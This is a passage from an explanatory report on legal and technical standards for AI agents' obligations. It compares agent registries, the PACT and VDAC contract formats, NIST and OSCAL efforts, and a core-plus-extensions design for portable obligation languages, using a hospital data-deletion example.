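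A compulsory register would also give its operator a lot of power. The register could reveal which companies use which agents, and AULA lets an authority disable an agent by revoking its registration. In the proposed design, the public can look up an agent but not its owner's name, which the registrar discloses only as the law provides. This keeps the name from competitors, but a government could change the law to get it. Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of companies that build or deploy AI. They haven't settled whether it must also be independent of the services that track each agent's current legal status, and they haven't analysed in detail what happens if such a service is malicious or unavailable.

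A government could reduce these risks by starting with a voluntary register for one field, such as banking, where companies already have to identify their customers. That would also show whether registration prevents enough harm to justify making it compulsory.

### Two formats that don't fit together

Two formats proposed in 2026 for agent contracts cover very different agreements. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) covers paid work and what the parties owe each other if it goes wrong, while *Verifiable Data Access Contract (VDAC)* (Jovancevic, 2026) covers agreements between a website and an agent seeking its data.

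| | PACT | VDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | A buyer, a seller and a facilitator that holds the money | A website and an agent |
| Terms | Fixed fields for the task, deadline, price, checking and liability | Anything the two parties agree |
| Field or term that the software doesn't understand | It must reject the contract | It carries the term without interpreting it |
| Payment | Required | Left to the parties |
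| Evidence | The delivered work and a verifier's verdict | Matching logs that both parties keep |

In PACT, the buyer hands the price to the facilitator, and the seller deposits a bond to provide compensation if the work is faulty. In the draft's example, the price is 180 units of a digital currency and the bond is 18. A verifier checks the work, the facilitator pays the seller if it passes, and anyone then has an hour to challenge the result. The contract also caps what the seller can lose under it. The facilitator's clock governs every deadline, which settles a problem found in other languages.

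PACT would suit the firm's duty to produce the analysis better than its other duties. If the firm delivers the analysis on day 2 and the verifier approves it, the firm could get its bond back an hour later, with 28 days left to delete the records. The hospital could ask for a much longer challenge period, but only what the seller delivers counts under PACT, and a secret copy sent to Brazil wouldn't appear in the analysis. The hospital also couldn't add its own field for deletion, because conforming software would reject the whole contract.

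VDAC would accept the deletion clause as a signed term. The agent would cite the contract in each data request, and both sides would log the request. But the format doesn't define what the clause means, so the firm's software couldn't determine from VDAC alone that anything was due by day 30. The firm would also delete the data after its last request, when the hospital had no more traffic to log.

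A program that converted a VDAC contract to PACT would have to invent a price, a bond and a cap on liability. A program that converted PACT to VDAC could copy the entire PACT contract in as a term, but VDAC wouldn't enforce payment. The most promising link is a field in VDAC that can refer to an outside procedure for working out and verifying a term. A portable obligation language could supply that procedure, and VDAC would handle the signatures and logs.

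Neither format gives a duty legal force. VDAC leaves enforcement and jurisdiction to the parties, and PACT explicitly creates no right to sue and leaves other legal remedies in place.

The IETF also endorses neither, though it publishes both as Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Individuals wrote these two, whereas an IETF working group is developing the AI Preferences vocabulary. Sharma presents PACT as an experiment that will succeed if two independently written facilitators can settle contracts between parties using different software, with results that either can check. That would be a good test for any portable language.

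### What standards bodies and governments are doing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, as well as research on their security and identity. It began with two requests for comment, one on the security of agents and one on how to identify and authorise them. Better identification would help the hospital confirm that it was dealing with the firm's agent, but neither request proposed a format for stating what one party owes another.

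Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a common format for describing AI systems. They call each description an AI risk manifest. At a minimum it would report on bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, and different countries could apply their own laws to the same file. Their example includes these two entries:

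```
"eu_ai_act_risk_tier":   "high_risk"
"nist_ai_rmf_function":  "MANAGE"
```

The example also shows how hard it is to align different countries' rules. "High risk" is a category in the EU's AI Act that carries legal duties. "Manage" is one of four activities that every organisation following NIST's voluntary AI risk framework is supposed to carry out. A program can read both values, but it can't determine from "Manage" how risky the system is.

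Critics of such formats worry that standards can't keep up with AI and that large companies will comply more easily than small ones. Wasi and colleagues reply that developers already pay to adapt the same system to each country's rules, which hurts small companies most, and that a modular standard can change as the technology does. This seems plausible for a short file of measurements, but less convincing if regulators still ask for their own paperwork. The proposal includes no trial with regulators. A manifest also describes a system, so the hospital could learn something from it about the firm's model, but not whether the firm had promised to delete the records.

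Wasi and colleagues want governments to encourage adoption through what they buy. The United States has tried something similar with the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a NIST format for recording how a computer system meets security requirements. NIST released version 1.0 in June 2021. A year later, Amazon's cloud business announced that it had submitted the first OSCAL security plan to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. In July 2024, the White House budget office gave agencies two years to make sure their compliance software could read and produce files in OSCAL or a successor format.

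The deadline came five years after version 1.0, and it isn't clear how many agencies met it. In the meantime, FedRAMP began testing a faster approval process in which companies submit machine-readable evidence but don't have to use OSCAL. Agencies were only required to have software that could handle OSCAL files, so even full compliance wouldn't show that anyone relied on the files to make decisions. OSCAL spread slowly even though it had a public specification, a respected standards body and a very large customer, none of which an obligation language for AI agents would have at the start.

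### A common core with local extensions

Countries won't agree on one set of rules for AI agents, so a portable language would probably need a small shared core and extensions for local law. Wasi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for risk manifests in their conference slides, with an international body publishing major versions every few years and leaving room for local modules.

For obligations, the core could contain the seven parts of a duty, the default rule, and the versions of any definitions. An evaluator in Canada could then determine from a German hospital's contract who had to delete what and by when. German lawmakers could change a local rule without asking every other country to update its software.

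The difficulty is deciding how the Canadian evaluator should handle an extension it doesn't recognize. Ignoring the extension, as P3P did with unfamiliar codes, keeps the file readable but may change its meaning. Rejecting the file, much as AP2 does with unfamiliar limits, is safer, but then the obligation isn't portable to that evaluator.

The digital certificates that secure websites offer a compromise. Their issuers can mark an extension as "critical", and software that doesn't recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate, but it may ignore any other. The hospital's terms could use the same idea:

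```
Core:                   the firm must delete the records before day 30
Extension, critical:    a court order to keep evidence suspends the duty
Extension, optional:    a German translation of the clause
```

An evaluator that skipped the translation would still reach the right verdict, but one that skipped the rule about court orders might report a violation when the firm was obeying a judge. It is therefore reasonable to make an extension critical if it could change any verdict.

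However, critical extensions would gradually split the language. With ten of them, a contract could use any of 1,024 combinations, and no developer would test them all. Organisations would tend to support only the extensions common in their own country, so a contract that needed several from elsewhere would fail to load.

Even a contract that uses only the core can have different effects in different countries. Suppose the hospital's terms charge the firm €1 million for each day it is late in deleting the records. If the firm is five days late, every evaluator can return "violated" and calculate a charge of €5 million. An English court might refuse to enforce the charge if it was out of all proportion to the hospital's legitimate interest in prompt deletion, and a court elsewhere might apply another test. The parties should therefore name the governing law and the court in the core, although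 some national laws apply whatever a contract provides. The Law Commission identified the rules on cross-border disputes as one of two areas where smart legal contracts need more legal work, and it has since started a project on those rules.

Whoever maintained the core would also have to turn down most requests to enlarge it. Users of a popular extension will want it in the core so that everyone has to support it, but each addition makes the language more expensive to implement for a small company or a country that doesn't need it.
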